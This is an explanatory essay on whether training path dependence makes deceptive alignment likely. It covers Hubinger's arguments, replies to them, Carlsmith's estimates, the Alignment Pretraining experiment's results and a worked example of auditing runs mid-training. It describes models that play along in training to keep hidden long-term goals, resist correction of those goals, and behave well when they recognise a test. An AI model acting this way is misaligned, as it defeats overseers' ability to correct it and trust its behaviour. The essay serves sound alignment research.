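Some approaches to alignment would design training to favour solutions according to a fixed rule, such as preferring the shortest program, the smallest circuit or the fewest steps of computation. This might be possible if SGD samples approximately from a prior that developers can shape. The outcome of training would have to depend little on data order and temporary interventions, because otherwise the probability of each solution would depend on more than the rule. Outcomes could still vary widely across seeds, and the finished model need not be predictable from the model halfway through training.

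But low sensitivity alone would not give developers the prior they want. A training procedure could lead every run to the solution that is quickest to reach, even if the rule favours another. Hebbar and Hubinger point out that training may have no path to the favoured solution, or that other features may remove its gradient first, as happened with the duplicate inputs in deep linear networks.

### How the order of learning could lead to deception

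Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is likely whether path dependence is high or low. Both of his arguments assume training tasks so varied and difficult that a model must understand what its developers want in order to do well. He compares three kinds of model that would meet this requirement:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal itself.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to do whatever a certain source, such as a person's instructions, specifies.
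- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does what training rewards in order to pursue that goal later.

The argument for high path dependence follows the order in which a model's goals and knowledge develop.

1. The model first learns proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, a game-playing agent always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level and learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.
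2. SGD improves the model's proxies and its knowledge of the world at the same time, because each brings diminishing returns. The proxies are therefore still imperfect when the model learns that it is in training and what training rewards.
3. The model now knows more about the developers' aim than its proxies reflect. Any change that puts this knowledge to use will improve its performance.
4. One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to the developers' aim, which makes the model corrigibly aligned. But the pointer is hard to get right. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees may follow a person instead of its mother. SGD would have to correct many such errors.
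5. Another change turns the proxies into long-term goals. A model that wants coins far into the future has a reason to do what training rewards now, so that it can pursue coins later. It immediately uses everything it knows about the developers' aim, so Hubinger thinks this change is easier and improves performance faster.
6. Once the model plays along, its behaviour in training is the same whatever its long-term goal. The loss gives no reason to change that goal, so an accidental early proxy can survive.

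If the proxies had become perfect before the model learned about its training, deception would have brought no improvement, and the model would have stayed aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for complex goals, but says it might be easier to achieve for a simple goal such as predicting text.

### How a preference for simplicity could lead to deception

When path dependence is low, the order of learning does not matter, so Hubinger compares the finished models. Only one goal matches the developers' aim exactly, and a limited number of pointers refer to it. But almost any long-term goal could motivate a model to pretend to share that aim, so there are far more deceptive models than aligned ones.

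Hubinger makes the same point by dividing each model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning, so the difference in complexity comes from the goal. Suppose the intended goal takes 200 bits to specify, the best pointer 60 bits and the deceptive model's simple long-term goal 20 bits. If each additional bit halves a solution's probability, the deceptive model is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely as the pointer model. These figures are illustrative, and Hubinger does not know whether the real disadvantage of aligned models is closer to 10 bits, a factor of about 1,000, or 10,000 bits, which would require a very different way of training.

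A preference for fast computation would instead work against deception, because a deceptive model has to reason about why it should act aligned. Hubinger doubts that this will help much. In the experiment he cites, the smallest language models that could fit the training data generalised worst, so he expects developers to avoid a strong preference for speed.

Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence. He reaches the same conclusion whether path dependence is high or low, but the remedies differ. If it is high, researchers can inspect and correct a model's proxies before the model has any reason to hide them. Hubinger thinks that training a model that is already deceptive would probably teach it to hide the deception better. If path dependence is low, an early correction may not last, and developers would have to change the inductive bias.

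### Replies to Hubinger's arguments

One commenter questioned whether the argument for high path dependence describes path dependence at all. The argument seems to assume that every step lowers the loss on the whole training set as fast as possible, and that training never moves between solutions with equal loss. Under those assumptions, a given starting point leads to the same sequence of updates however the examples are ordered. The objection is correct about data order, but Hubinger's argument relies on other kinds of dependence. Runs with different starting weights could still reach different solutions, and so could a run in which someone corrected the proxies early.

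Another commenter asked why the step-by-step analysis should apply only when path dependence is high. The same steps could occur in either case, but when path dependence is low, training could later replace the deceptive model with another kind that the inductive bias favours. This change could be very slow because both models would have the same loss.

A more detailed reply disputes the individual steps. A model may need considerable planning ability before it can have a long-term goal, so aligned solutions might be easier to reach earlier in training. The model's knowledge might also never get ahead of its proxy goals. If the model represents the developers' aim because doing so helps it choose actions, its goals and its knowledge would improve together.

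The same commenter doubts that deceptive models are much simpler than aligned ones. To act as if it were aligned, a deceptive model must represent the developers' aim somewhere in its knowledge of the world. An aligned model can use that representation as its goal, so it doesn't need to store a second description. On this account, the 200 bits in the example would be part of the knowledge that every capable model has, and the difference in complexity between the goals could be small.

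Robert Kirk's reply to Hebbar and Hubinger's post also implies that if path dependence varies between training processes, developers can choose one partly for how path-dependent it is. They might want a process in which early traits persist within a run and different runs still reach similar results, a combination that Hubinger considers possible. Developers have some control over sensitivity, since a longer warm-up made ResNets more stable. But that result concerned basins, and warm-up length might not affect a model's goals.

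### Carlsmith's assessment

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) also separates arguments about the path SGD takes from arguments about the finished model. Carlsmith gives a subjective estimate of 25 per cent that a model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. His estimate applies to a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans, and has learned long, varied real-world tasks by standard methods. In the comments on his talk, Hubinger gave a 90 per cent chance that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, but asked readers not to take the number too seriously. The two estimates are not directly comparable because Hubinger's has no limit on scale.

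Carlsmith agrees that many different goals could motivate deception. But he thinks these goals make a model only slightly simpler, because aligned and deceptive models both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. He guesses that the additional reasoning deception requires outweighs this advantage. Before a model understands its situation, training also penalises such goals whenever pursuing them reduces the model's reward. He suggests more intensive adversarial training at that stage, an early intervention of the kind Hebbar and Hubinger discuss.

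He also questions whether an early goal would survive once the model starts to play along. SGD keeps adjusting the whole model, and regularisation could change the goal if its content no longer affects behaviour. The deception might then outlast the original goal, so an audit that identified the goal early in training could be right about the deception but wrong about the finished model's goal. A model that expected its goal to change would also have less reason to play along to protect it.

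### Alignment in pretraining

A later commenter on Hubinger's talk pointed out that language models start with tendencies learned from human text, and further training modifies these. If so, their first proxies may depend on how AI is described in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a shorter stage called midtraining.

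One model trained on the unchanged text. Another trained on the text with most discussion of AI removed, using a filter that flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Two others trained on the unchanged text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents describing AI systems choosing either harmful or aligned actions in high-stakes situations.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. The added documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. They kept another 1,503 scenarios separate to test whether the effects would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training (the later stages that turn it into an assistant).

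| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding positive examples had a much larger effect than removing discussion of AI, and that effect generalised to the separate scenarios. The harmful examples had a small effect that did not generalise.

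All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Afterwards, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unchanged text. This gap is direct evidence that behaviour learned in pretraining can persist through post-training.

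The harmful examples did not have a similar lasting effect. After post-training, the model that had seen them chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unchanged text, reversing the original difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made misaligned behaviour easier for post-training to target. Later training can also overwrite desirable traits, as it did with the safe answers in Ji and colleagues' experiments.

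The results are less informative about whether a trait must form early. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the aligned documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Adding the documents late was therefore almost as effective, with about a tenth as many added tokens. Before post-training, it was more effective. A stricter test of early influence would add the documents only in the first part of pretraining and measure how much of their effect remained.

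Each model took about 20,000 hours to train on an H100 chip, which was too expensive for the researchers to repeat runs with different seeds. The small differences could therefore be due to chance, but the 25-point gap is much less likely to be. The post-training was also simpler than that of leading models. It included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. More targeted post-training might have removed more of the gap. The models that had seen the aligned documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

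The scenarios measure which action a model selects, not why. A deceptively aligned model could choose the aligned action every time, though models of this size probably cannot carry out such a strategy. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting post-training with values close to the intended ones could make a model less likely to acquire a misaligned goal and then protect it. In Hubinger's terms, the model would have better proxies before it understood its training. Tice and colleagues have not tested this.

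### An audit at 30 per cent of training

Suppose researchers audit ten runs at 30 per cent of training and find an unwanted trait in four. If these runs are a random sample, the true share of runs with the trait at that stage could plausibly be anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The share at the end also depends on what happens next. If a is the probability that a run with the trait keeps it, and b is the probability that a run without it acquires it, then

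expected final share = 0.4a + 0.6b.

| What happens after the audit | a | b | Expected final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run stays as it is | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| The earlier state has no influence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40% |
| A later solution removes the trait | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The other runs acquire the trait later | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The final share is 40 per cent whether the audit predicts every run perfectly or has no predictive value, so researchers need to finish the runs and compare each one's early and final results. If the same four runs have the trait at the end, the audit was probably informative, because four runs picked at random from the ten would match them with a probability of only 1 in 210. If only three of those four have it, along with one of the other six, chance would produce a match at least this good about 12 per cent of the time.

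The audit can also be wrong. If it misjudges each run 10 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, two audits of the same ten checkpoints will disagree on about two of them. The researchers could mistake this disagreement for a change in the trait, so they should audit each checkpoint more than once, with different questions. Further audits at 50, 70 and 90 per cent of training would show when the results begin to predict the final models.

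Copying a run that has a trait 30 per cent of the way through training, then continuing each copy with different randomness, can show whether the trait was already fixed by then. If all the copies keep it, later chance events probably have little effect on it. Training a run with the trait and a run without it in the same way from that point would show whether their different histories still matter.

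To find out whether an early correction works, the researchers would train the trait out of some copies of the model and leave others alone. They should test the finished copies in situations the correction did not cover, in case it changed behavior only in the situations it did cover. If people will use the post-trained model, the tests should also come after post-training, since that could remove the trait or bring it back.

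With these results, researchers can use an audit during a new run to estimate whether it will finish with the trait. If 80 per cent of earlier runs with the trait kept it and 20 per cent of those without it acquired it later, a new run would have an 80 per cent chance of finishing with the trait if the audit found it and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. These figures apply only to similar runs, and a larger model might develop differently. If the trait is deception, the model might also recognise the final test and behave well. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the model to tell whether the trait had gone or the model was hiding it.
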